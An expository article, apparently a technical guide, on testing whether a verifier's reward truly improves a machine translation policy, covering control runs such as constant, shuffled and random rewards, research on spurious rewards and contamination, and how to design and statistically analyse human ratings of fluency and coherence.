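The simulations also suggest why the information in the BLEU reward made so little difference. REINFORCE can promote a word only after the model has sampled it. Even with a noise-free reward, the best word became the most probable after 100,000 updates only if it started in second place. In the real system, when the base model's top-ranked word was wrong, the reference word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

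Subtracting a constant from the rewards so that they average zero usually speeds up REINFORCE, because outputs with below-average rewards then become less probable. Here it stopped the system from learning at all, as one would expect if the gain came from reinforcing every sample.

### Where the reward made a difference

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the base model had little left to learn. They fine-tuned two German-to-English systems on the IWSLT14 collection of translated talks, again with BLEU as the reward. One system had already been trained on IWSLT14 and the other on WMT15 data, so the talks were a new domain for the second system. The scores below are averages of three runs, with translations produced by a beam search that keeps five candidates at a time.

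| Training on the talks | Same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, plain REINFORCE | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, running average subtracted, temperature 0.95 | 34.51 | 24.86 |
| BLEU reward, minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on the reference translations | – | 29.38 |

Minimum risk training draws several translations of each sentence and weights them relative to one another, so raising one weight lowers the others. It gained 6.7 points in the new domain, compared with 4.5 for the best version of REINFORCE. In the familiar domain, no method gained much more than half a point, except with greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next word), where the largest gain was about one point.

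The new-domain results are strong evidence that sharpening did not cause the change. The constant reward concentrated probability on the top word more than any other reward, but it made the translations worse at the learning rate used in the other runs. At a tenth of that rate, it raised BLEU by 0.09 on average.

The same-domain results are less decisive because the constant reward hardly changed the model. It raised the average probability of the top word by only 1%, compared with 25% for plain REINFORCE with the BLEU reward, so the run could not be used to test whether sharpening improves BLEU. Kiegeland and Kreutzer therefore did not show that Choshen and colleagues' result was wrong for a system trained further on data from its original domain.

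Together, the two studies suggest that a reward can produce a visible gain only where the base model can still improve. If the translation team fine-tunes on the same news sentences that its base model trained on, even an excellent verifier may add almost nothing. The team would learn more from a second experiment on text that the base model translates badly, such as legal contracts.

Both studies used BLEU as the reward and as the measure of success, so the large gains show only that the policy learned to raise BLEU. Neither study tested a learned reward or asked human raters whether the translations were better. Supervised training on the references beat every reinforcement-learning method in the new domain. Kiegeland and Kreutzer think reinforcement learning is promising when there are no references but a person or a model can score the outputs.

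### Random rewards on mathematics benchmarks

The same problem came up again on a larger scale with large language models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, reviews the dispute that followed *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on the 500-problem MATH-500 test set. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 points, while rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. On those figures, only 7.7 points of the gain required information about which answers were right.

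Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics contest.

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5's training data included problems from the MATH-500 test, a leak called contamination. When given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, both models' completion rates were 0%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

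To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not have seen in its earlier training. They then trained the model on 700 of them and kept 300 for validation. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and produced marginal gains at best, which faded as the expressions grew from 5 steps to 10. Inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

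### Clipping and the strength of the starting model

Contamination would explain what the model retrieves, but not how a random reward could trigger the retrieval. Shao and colleagues suggested that the cause was clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that stops raising or lowering a token's probability once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. At that setting, a token with a probability of 0.10 reaches the upper limit at 0.12. A token at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its rise. Random increases and decreases might then fail to cancel out, making likely tokens even more likely.

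Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, switched clipping off to test whether it explains the gains from random rewards. Random rewards often still improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 without clipping, and sometimes made it worse with clipping. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in these runs. By their calculation, the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in either case, so the gain required neither clipping nor lower entropy.

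Chen and colleagues think that the strength of the starting model matters more. If most of a model's sampled answers are right, a random reward will favour a wrong one less often. They report that random rewards improved a strong Llama model distilled from a reasoning model, but did not give similar gains to the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The small Qwen model may also have seen the test, which would mean that contamination alone is not enough to produce the effect. But the distilled Llama's base and teacher models also showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, so the experiment does not show whether random rewards can help a model that has not seen the test.

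### Random rewards on OLMo checkpoints

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed that they can. It tested OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, on newly generated arithmetic word problems. It compared a checkpoint from the end of pre-training, when the model had read mostly web text, with one from shortly after the switch to a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts.

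The earlier checkpoint started at 2.5% accuracy. Correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. The later checkpoint started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Most of that average gain came from four runs that ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average change with random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

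Mao and colleagues also trained both checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 4.5 points with one set of answers and 13.7 with the other, while the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 and 2.9. The number of right answers rewarded by chance was identical for both checkpoints, so Chen and colleagues' explanation cannot account for the difference.

They then replaced the questions with random tokens. One checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. A task instruction was therefore enough to bring out useful behaviour, even with no problem to solve and no information in the reward.

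The range of prompts also seems to matter. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 3 with random rewards on either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 mixed ones. They conclude that narrow training can improve a model in that domain if it already tends to answer correctly, while broad training makes the model less capable and its outputs more random. The narrow set was also a hundred times smaller, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of prompt variety from the effect of the number of prompts.

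Clipping is the weakest of the proposed explanations, because the gains appear without it. Sharpening may contribute in some runs but cannot be the general cause. Contamination is a good reason to distrust Qwen2.5's scores on MATH-500, but it does not explain the gains on newly generated problems. The explanation that fits the most evidence is that training on a narrow task can bring out a skill the model already has but uses unreliably. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this skill could be shallow, such as a more reliable way of producing answers. Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unresolved.

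A team with a verifier needs to know how large the effect is in its own system, but it doesn't need to settle the mechanism. The OLMo results show that the size of the effect depends on the checkpoint, the prompts and the seed. A translation system trains on a single narrow task, so a control run could plausibly improve it.

### Five controls in order of cost

The table lists the comparisons by the resources they need, from least to most. The simple metric comes last because it needs a reference for every training prompt. If the team already has the references, the simple-metric run needs fewer resources than the one with shuffled rewards, which requires the verifier to score every output.

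| Comparison | Extra cost | What it rules out if the verifier-trained policy is still better |
|---|---|---|
| Base model at a lower temperature | Some decoding | The gain came from a uniformly sharper distribution |
| Continued supervised training | Training without sampling | More practice with the data and prompt format was enough |
| Constant reward | Reinforcement learning without a verifier | Reinforcing the model's own samples was enough |
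| Shuffled rewards | Reinforcement learning with the verifier | Rewards of the same sizes were enough, whichever outputs received them |
| Simple metric as reward | Reinforcement learning with references | A cheap reward would have done as well |

**Lowering the temperature** means dividing the model's raw word scores by a number below 1, which makes its likely words more likely. Choshen and colleagues cite earlier work in which this matched the gains from training a generator against a discriminator. The comparison is useless with greedy decoding, which picks the same top word at any temperature. The team should choose the temperature on a development set, not the test set.

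**Continued supervised training.** The team can train the base model on its own translations of the new sentences, which adds more training but no outside information. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that this gained at most 0.1 BLEU in their new domain. Training on human references is a tougher comparison because it gives the model information that the verifier-trained policy never had. If the reference-trained model does better, that would show that the verifier was a worse use of money, but not that it had no effect.

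A **constant reward** works as a control with plain REINFORCE, but not with GRPO or any other method that subtracts an accurate average, because the subtraction leaves every reward at zero. The constant should be close to the verifier's mean score, because a larger reward produces larger updates.

**Shuffled rewards.** With GRPO, the team can shuffle the verifier's scores among the translations of the same sentence. If the four scores for a sentence are −1.2, −0.3, 0 and +1.6, the control run assigns the same four scores in random order. A sentence whose translations all get equal scores still produces no update, as in the real run, whereas purely random rewards would produce one.

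As the two policies drift apart, the verifier will score them differently, so their rewards will no longer match. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, avoided this with a design from animal experiments. Two copies of a model started from identical weights, and one received the other's rewards regardless of its own answers. The copies whose rewards depended on their answers later learned a new task faster. Schulz notes that ordinary evaluation may not reveal this difference.

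*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a learned reward from a language-model judge with a random reward, using the same data, steps and optimiser. The random-reward run gained 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant. With the judge's reward, the gain on MATH-500 grew from about 3 points on easier problems to 6.9 on the hardest, closely following a run that used the answer key. The random reward produced no such pattern. Matching the answer-key run across difficulty levels is better evidence that the learned reward caused the gains than matching its average alone.

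### What the runs must have in common

A control run is informative only if it differs from the verifier run in the reward and in little else.

- **Data and steps.** Both runs should start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts, number of updates and samples per prompt. The team should also choose the final checkpoint by the same rule.
- **KL divergence.** A control run that has barely moved from the base model cannot show what movement does, as in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's same-domain experiment. The team can save checkpoints from both runs and compare those with about the same KL divergence from the base model.
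- **Output length.** If the verifier-trained policy writes longer translations, its advantage may come from length. The team should report the average length for each run and repeat the comparison on sentences where the two lengths are similar.

The control and verifier runs often cannot be matched on both training steps and KL divergence, because an informative reward tends to push the policy consistently in one direction, while random updates partly cancel. The simplest solution is to plot each run's score against its KL divergence and report the comparison both at equal steps and at equal KL divergence. The control may also need its own learning rate. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's constant reward did damage at the rate that suited the BLEU reward, and a control that fails because of poor settings makes the verifier look better than it is.

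### BLEU in place of a reward model

Shuffled rewards can show that the verifier's information mattered, but not that a trained model was needed to supply it. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained model was needed for general instruction following, where BLEU has a poor reputation because a good answer can take many forms.

They first checked how often BLEU agreed with human preferences on nearly 900 pairs of chatbot responses. With five reference answers written by language models, BLEU matched the human choice 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 8 billion parameters matched it 76.7% of the time, and always picking the longer response matched it 65.1% of the time.

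Next they trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 difficult prompts, using BLEU against a single reference, the 8-billion-parameter reward model or a random number as the reward. They also ran supervised training on the same prompts. An LLM judge scored the results on four benchmarks, with these averages:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
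| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Supervised | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training the larger Qwen model with the reward model raised its score by 11.6 points. Training with a random reward raised it by only 1.0, so nearly all of the improvement depended on information in the reward. But training with BLEU as the reward raised it by 10.3, so the reward model's advantage over a formula was only 1.3 points. On the smaller Qwen model, that advantage was 2.4 points. On Llama, which had already received supervised training on the larger pool of prompts, another round of supervised training beat both rewards.

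Chang and colleagues also asked two raters to compare 120 pairs of responses, one from the larger Qwen model trained with BLEU and the other from the same model trained with the reward model. The raters did not know which was which and could declare a tie. One rater judged the BLEU model's response at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. Where both had a clear preference, their agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

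These ratings are weaker support for equality than they may appear. "At least as good" counts ties in BLEU's favour, so the second rater preferred the reward model's response in 47.5% of pairs and may have preferred BLEU's in fewer. The raters were also co-authors, though they had not seen any outputs before. They compared the two trained policies only with each other, so only the LLM judge provides evidence that either one improved on the base model.

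BLEU takes little compute as a reward, but the references it relies on carry a lot of information. People wrote some of them and language models wrote the rest. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model may be unnecessary when good references exist. This result is less relevant to a team that adopted a verifier because it had no references.

Control runs are worth reading as well as scoring. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% of its responses with "Certainly!", a word found in under 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a latent tendency in the base model. A team that notices a new pattern like this can check whether the control policy shows it too.

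### A constant-reward run that reaches 34.3 BLEU

Suppose the translation team trains with plain REINFORCE and repeats its run with a constant reward. The base model scores 34.0 BLEU, the constant-reward policy 34.3 and the verifier-trained policy 34.4. The team cannot cite the full 0.4-point gain as evidence for the verifier, because a constant reward produced 0.3 points of gain without it. The team should check output length first, since a one per cent correction in length could account for the whole constant-reward gain.

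The 0.1-point difference is an imprecise estimate of the verifier's contribution. If BLEU varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.42. The 95% interval for the verifier's contribution then extends from about −0.7 to +0.9. By the formula for the number of runs, the team would need nine runs of each kind to detect a true difference of 0.4, and about 141 of each to detect one of 0.1. A 0.1-point difference would reveal too little about quality to justify 282 training runs.

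The two policies may still differ in translation quality despite their similar BLEU scores. The team can run the verifier on the constant-reward policy's translations. If they average 0.63, against 0.74 for the verifier-trained policy, training on the verifier's scores changed the translations in a way that barely affects BLEU. To learn whether the change is an improvement, the team should ask raters to compare the verifier-trained policy with both the constant-reward policy and the base model, because a win over the base model alone could come from the training that both policies share.

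## Designing and analysing human ratings to settle the question

The translation team has a verifier-trained policy that scores 34.4 BLEU and a constant-reward policy that scores 34.3. To find out whether readers would prefer one policy's German to the other's, the team has to ask them. It should settle six things, in this order, before it collects any ratings:

1. Which systems to compare.
2. Which passages to use.
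3. How to hide which system wrote each translation.
4. What to ask about fluency and coherence, and in what format.
5. Who the raters are.
6. How many ratings to collect and how to analyse them.

Many published studies leave some of this out. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 recent papers in which people rated long generated texts. About half the papers gave the guidelines that raters followed, and 9% reported statistical measures. None used a power analysis to calculate how many ratings the study needed. They excluded machine translation, where practices may differ, but they also gave credit for any mention of an item, however brief.

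### Systems and passages

The main comparison is between the verifier-trained policy and the constant-reward policy. The team also needs a comparison with the base model, because training on a constant reward can damage a model, as it did in one of Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments. Outperforming a damaged model wouldn't show that the translations had improved.

The passages should be a random sample of the text that the system will translate in use, with nothing from the training data. *Better than Random* (2024) surveyed papers in which people rated only part of a test set, and up to 39.3% gave no information on how the researchers had picked that part. A hand-picked sample can favour one system even if nobody intends it. A sample of the passages whose verifier scores improved most can also do this, because it over-represents the features that the verifier rewards.

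Each passage should be several sentences long, because raters can't judge from a single sentence whether sentences fit together. If both policies translate a passage identically, the team can record a tie without paying a rater, but it must include those ties when it reports the overall effect. For example, if a quarter of the translations are identical and the verifier-trained policy wins 58% of the rest, its win rate over all passages is 56%, counting each tie as half a win.

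### Hiding which system wrote what

Raters shouldn't know which system produced which text, and removing the names isn't always enough to hide this. In *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020) compared DataTuner, their system for turning structured data into sentences, with a rival whose output on one dataset was all in lower case, with stray spaces around the punctuation. They put DataTuner's output in lower case and fixed the rival's spacing so that neither difference would influence the raters.

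The translation team should likewise remove differences that come from its software, such as a stray space added by a script, and keep those that come from the policies, such as a broken heading.

The team should also randomise which translation appears on the left in each comparison. If raters who see no difference choose the left-hand text 55% of the time, and the verifier-trained policy's translation is always on the left, it will win 55% of comparisons without being any better. The team should record the placement so that the analysis can estimate any preference for one side.

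### Telling raters what fluency and coherence mean

Harkous and colleagues had raters score fluency with a slider on a seven-point scale, and told them that a highly fluent text is "grammatical, natural, and could have been produced by a skilled native speaker". On a set of restaurant descriptions, DataTuner's texts averaged 5.46, while the human-written texts averaged 4.42. Several of the low-scoring human texts were informal or awkwardly built, such as "It serves Chinese food for less." A native speaker could easily write that sentence, so raters seem to have marked down informality despite the definition. A policy might therefore gain fluency points by becoming more formal.

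Factual errors might also affect fluency scores. On WebNLG, a dataset of encyclopedia facts, DataTuner beat an older system by 0.69 points on fluency, although their BLEU scores were close. Harkous and colleagues conjectured that raters had treated nonsense such as "has a runway length of Shehbaz Sharif" as a break in fluency. Another cause they gave was that the older system often left placeholders in its text.

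Harkous and colleagues' own comparison of DataTuner versions gives the conjecture little support. On the same dataset, the share of texts that raters judged accurate rose from 72% in the simplest version to 84% in the full one, while the fluency score fell only from 5.27 to 5.23. Subtle factual errors apparently had little effect on fluency scores, though absurd ones still might. The safest approach is to ask about accuracy separately, as they did, and to tell raters to ignore accuracy when they judge fluency.

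The definition of coherence varies more from study to study. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, defined it as consistency with the human-written opening that the model had to continue. A text earned 5 only if the opening supported or implied everything in it, and 1 if it was off topic or contradicted the opening. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, asked raters only how relevant the continuation was to the prompt. Under either definition, an on-topic text could score well even if its sentences were in a confusing order.

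When Su and colleagues applied a new decoding method to an ordinary GPT-2 model, the output became very repetitive. Raters scored it much lower than standard sampling for fluency (2.29 against 3.32) but only slightly lower for coherence (2.78 against 2.92). Repetitive text usually stays close to the topic of its opening, so raters had little reason to mark it down for coherence. A study that defined coherence as good organisation would probably have found a larger drop.

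*Progressive Generation of Long Text with Pretrained Language Models* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduces ProGen, a system that first writes a passage's most informative words and then fills in the rest in stages. Three students rated 50 news articles from each system for fluency and coherence on five-point scales. They also judged the fit between sentences directly by marking whether each sentence was coherent with the text before it.

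| System | Fluency | Coherence of the passage | Coherent sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 4.59 | 2.95 | 70% |
| ProGen | 4.46 | 3.83 | 86% |

If Tan and colleagues had asked only about fluency, BART would have come out slightly ahead. With 50 articles per system, chance could easily produce the 0.13-point gap in fluency, but the 0.88-point gap in coherence is much too large to be chance. The raters' scores correlated at only 0.52, so individual scores were fairly noisy. The two coherence measures agree, which makes the result more convincing than either would be alone.

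The translation team could use wording like this:

- **Fluency:** "Take each sentence by itself. Which version is more natural and grammatical German?"
- **Coherence:** "Read the whole passage. In which version do the sentences fit together better? Look at pronouns, repeated terms, forms of address and the links between sentences."
- **Overall:** "Which version would you rather read?"

Raters who answer all three questions about one passage may let their overall impression decide every answer. Wang and colleagues avoided this by having one group rate fluency and another rate coherence, which requires more people and more reading. A precaution that takes less work is to ask about fluency first on half the passages and coherence first on the other half, and then check whether the order changed the answers.

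### Choosing a version, scoring it or marking its errors

Three formats are common, and they suit different purposes.

| Format | What it detects best | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side choice | Small differences between two systems | One judgment per pair | Can't show whether either text is good |
| Five-point scale | How good each system is | Two judgments per pair | Raters use the scale differently |
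| Error marking | Which kinds of error changed | Slow work by trained annotators | No credit for good writing beyond the absence of errors |

The case for side-by-side choice is that people compare two things more reliably than they score one. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) traces the idea to psychological research from 1927, but says systematic comparisons with single-item rating are lacking for generated text. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) provides some evidence from aesthetic judgments. Each rater's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when raters compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored items one at a time.

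The ranges overlap, and judging beauty isn't the same as judging coherence, so this is only modest support. The same experiment shows more clearly how differently people use a scale. One rater averaged 2.30 and another 3.65. One gave the extreme scores of 1 or 5 to 10% of items, and another to 81%.

Rating scales also make it hard to distinguish two good systems. The strong summarisers in *SummEval* averaged about 4.9 out of 5 for fluency, which left almost no room to show an improvement. In pairwise comparisons, raters can still say which of two excellent texts reads better. A scale is more useful for deciding whether a system is good enough to release, since a policy can win 70% of comparisons against a bad model and still be bad.

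Error marking shows which kinds of error changed. In the standard scheme for translation, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator highlights each error and labels its type and severity. A formula then adds up penalties, often 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Annotators could find, for example, that the verifier-trained policy makes fewer pronoun errors but more mistranslations, which a preference vote would not separate. They need instructions to look for inconsistencies across sentences, or they may miss the kind of incoherence that Kim and colleagues' translators missed when scoring one segment at a time.

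Scale ratings can be fairly cheap. For an article-continuation experiment, Su and colleagues paid five graders $400 each to score 1,800 texts on three qualities, which is about $1.11 per text, or 22 cents per grader per text. The translation team could use side-by-side comparisons for its main result and pay trained annotators to mark errors in perhaps 50 of the same passages.

### Choosing raters

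Native German speakers can judge fluency and coherence without seeing the English source, and probably should, because a rater who has read it may fill in a missing link from memory. Judging accuracy requires raters who read both languages well.

Readers of a study need to know who did the rating, but papers often omit this. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. The papers stated annotators' language proficiency for 24.0% of tasks and described training for 18.7%. They gave less detail for model evaluation than for dataset building.

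Wang and colleagues accepted crowdworkers from four English-speaking countries who had completed at least 500 tasks and had an approval rate above 98%. Rules like these remove careless workers but don't test judgment. The translation team could add a short training session and a few test passages with the sentences of one version shuffled. A rater who often finds the shuffled version more coherent either isn't reading or hasn't understood the question.

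The people who built the system shouldn't rate it. Even when outputs are unlabelled, a developer may recognise a policy by its typical behaviour. In Mei and colleagues' audit, 13% of the papers that described their raters used their own authors as raters.

Agreement between raters is worth reporting, but it needs care in interpretation. The usual measure is kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

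where *p_o* is the observed rate of agreement and *p_e* the rate expected by chance. Two raters who agree on 70% of pairs, when chance would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.4. Su and colleagues' graders reached 0.64 for fluency and 0.51 for coherence, which suggests that coherence was harder to judge consistently. Low agreement may mean that the instructions were unclear, that tastes differ or that the two texts are almost equally good. When texts really are equal, even excellent raters will agree only by chance.

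### How many comparisons the team needs

A study's power is its probability of finding a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. For side-by-side choices without ties, the number of independent comparisons needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(0.5\,z_\alpha + z_\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

where *p* is the true win rate. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, *z_α* is 1.960 and *z_β* is 0.842. At a win rate of 60%, the numerator is (0.980 + 0.412)², or 1.94, and dividing by 0.01 gives 194.

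| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 58% | 305 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

As with training runs, halving a win rate's margin over 50% roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed to detect it. The team should plan for the smallest win rate that would justify paying for the verifier, rather than the win rate it hopes to see.

For scale ratings, the number of texts needed from each system is about 15.7σ²/Δ², where σ is the standard deviation of the text scores and Δ is the true difference between the systems. If σ is 0.9 on a five-point scale, detecting a difference of 0.5 points takes about 50 texts per system, and detecting 0.2 points takes about 320. When both systems translate the same passages, the team can use 7.85v/Δ² instead, where v is the variance of the paired differences. This usually gives a smaller number because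 v is usually less than 2σ².

Human rating studies have long used samples that are too small. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) collected 117 rating-scale comparisons from papers at a 2019 conference. In 69% of them, people rated 100 items or fewer, most often with three ratings per item. Card and colleagues simulated such studies, using the variation they found in several large sets of ratings. Under typical conditions, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only if the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 0.8 points on a five-point scale, almost as large as ProGen's coherence gain.

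Significant results from small studies also exaggerate the true effect. Suppose the true win rate is 55% and the team collects 100 comparisons. It needs about 60 wins for a significant result, which will happen only about 15% of the time. When it does, the observed margin over 50% will be at least twice the true one. If researchers publish only significant results, readers will see overestimates.

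Sample sizes may have grown slightly since then. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which the median study rated 100 texts, and the median in Mei and colleagues' audit was 170. With 170 independent side-by-side comparisons, a study would detect a 60% win rate about three-quarters of the time and a 55% win rate about a quarter of the time.

### Several ratings from one passage or one rater

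These calculations assume that every comparison is independent. Two people who judge the same pair of translations see the same strengths and faults, so the second judgment adds less information than a judgment of a new pair would. If *m* people judge each pair and their judgments correlate at ρ, the effective number of judgments is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the team pays for 1,200 judgments, with three raters on each of 400 passages. If the correlation ρ between ratings of the same passage is 0.3, the judgments are equivalent to only 1,200 / (1 + 2 × 0.3) = 750 independent ones. One rater on each of 1,200 passages would give 1,200 independent judgments.

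Card and colleagues recommend more raters per item, which is good advice when the set of texts is fixed. The translation team can easily get new passages, so it should spread its raters over as many as possible. It might have three people judge 50 of the passages, just to estimate how much raters agree.

Wang and colleagues' study shows how much it can matter to correct for correlation between ratings of the same text. They compared a standard GPT model with one that looks up related text as it writes, and collected 8,000 ratings each for fluency and coherence. The averages differed by 0.008 points for fluency and 0.011 for coherence. But the 8,000 ratings covered only 400 texts, with 20 ratings per text. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1 and those of the same text correlated at 0.3, each model's 4,000 ratings would carry about as much information as 600 independent ones. The 95%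 margin of error on the difference would then be about 0.11 points, ten times the larger observed gap. The study is good evidence that the models were close, but it can't show which was better.

The same formula applies to raters, with *m* as the number of comparisons each person makes. Raters may differ consistently in taste, for example in whether they like literal translations. Suppose this makes the judgments of a single rater correlate at just 0.02. If four people make 100 comparisons each, the denominator is 2.98, so their 400 comparisons are equivalent to about 134 independent ones. If 40 people make ten each, the 400 are equivalent to about 339. Three raters who each make many comparisons can therefore give a poor estimate of other readers' preferences, even when their own are measured very precisely.

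### Ties

Forcing raters to pick a winner simplifies the analysis, but adds random answers when they see no difference. Allowing ties avoids this, though some raters use them much more than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, raters' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. The team could allow ties but ask raters to use them only after a second reading.

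Suppose that 400 comparisons produce 150 wins for the verifier-trained policy, 110 losses and 140 ties. The team could describe the result in several ways:

- It won 57.7% of the comparisons that had a winner.
- It won 55% if each tie counts as half a win.
- It was at least as good in 72.5% of comparisons.

The last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the constant-reward policy was at least as good in 62.5% of comparisons. Reporting the numbers of wins, ties and losses is clearest. For the significance test, the team can drop the ties and test whether 150 wins out of 260 is more than chance would produce (*p* is about 0.01). Dropping ties shrinks the sample, so the team must plan for more comparisons. If 35% end in ties and the team wants 194 decisive comparisons, it needs about 300 in total.

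### Fixing the analysis in advance

The team should write down its main question, sample size, treatment of ties and rules for excluding raters before it sees any results. Otherwise it could try several reasonable analyses and report the most favourable result, perhaps without realising it.

Stopping as soon as a result is significant is a common mistake. If the team tests after 100, 200, 300 and 400 comparisons and stops at the first *p*-value below 0.05, its chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 13%. Testing several qualities also makes false positives more likely. If the team will claim success when either fluency or coherence improves, it can use a 2.5% threshold for each, which raises the number of comparisons needed to detect a 60% win rate from 194 to 235.

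A mixed-effects model accounts for differences between passages and raters in one analysis. For side-by-side choices, a suitable model is

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta + \gamma s_{ij} + u_i + v_j$$

Here *P_ij* is the probability that rater *j* prefers the verifier-trained policy's translation of passage *i*. The main result is β. If β is zero, a typical rater has no preference on a typical passage. A value of 0.32 corresponds to a win rate of 58%. The variable *s_ij* is +1 if the policy's translation is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, so γ measures any preference for one side. The terms *u_i* and *v_j* allow the preference to vary by passage and by rater. With only one judgment per passage, the model can't separate the passage effect from random noise, so the team should leave *u_i* out. With only three or four raters, the estimate of how much raters differ will be unreliable.

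No simple formula gives the sample size for such a model, so Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The team assumes a true win rate and plausible differences between raters, generates a few thousand artificial datasets, and runs the planned analysis on each. Power is the share of datasets that produce a significant result in the right direction. The team can estimate realistic values from a pilot study of 50 comparisons, but should try several because a pilot that small gives only rough estimates.

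### Using automatic scores to reduce the number of ratings

The team can combine human ratings of a few hundred passages with automatic metric scores for thousands, without adding the metric's bias to the estimate. This method, known as a control variate, uses the metric only to correct for an unrepresentative sample of rated passages.

Suppose the team has 4,000 passages and raters judge a random 400 of them. Let *Y* be 1 if the rater prefers the verifier-trained policy and 0 otherwise, and let *X* be 1 if the metric prefers it and 0 otherwise. The corrected estimate is

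$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{Y}_{400} - \lambda\left(\bar{X}_{400} - \bar{X}_{4000}\right)$$

If raters prefer the policy in 58% of the 400 comparisons, and the metric scores it higher in 56% of the same 400 but 54% of all 4,000, the sample happened to contain slightly too many passages that suit the policy. With λ = 0.5, the corrected win rate is 58 − 0.5 × (56 − 54), or 57%.

Because the 400 passages are a random sample, the term in brackets averages zero over repeated samples, however bad the metric is. The correction therefore adds no bias if λ is fixed, and very little if the team estimates λ from the same ratings. The team can safely use even the verifier's own scores in the correction, although the policy trained on them, but not as a replacement for the ratings.

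With the best choice of λ and many unrated passages, the variance of the estimate falls by the factor

$$1-\rho^2$$

where ρ is now the correlation between the metric's preference and the rater's on individual passages. The team needs that fraction of the original ratings for the same precision.

| Correlation | Variance factor | Ratings needed in place of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 384 |
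| 0.3 | 0.91 | 364 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 204 |

In Novikova and colleagues' data, word-based metrics correlated with ratings at no more than 0.2 among average and good outputs. If BLEU had a correlation of 0.2 with raters' choices between two translations, the team would need about 16 fewer ratings out of 400. A high correlation across whole systems doesn't help, because the method depends on agreement on individual passages. A single rater's choice between two good translations is also partly noise, which no metric can predict.

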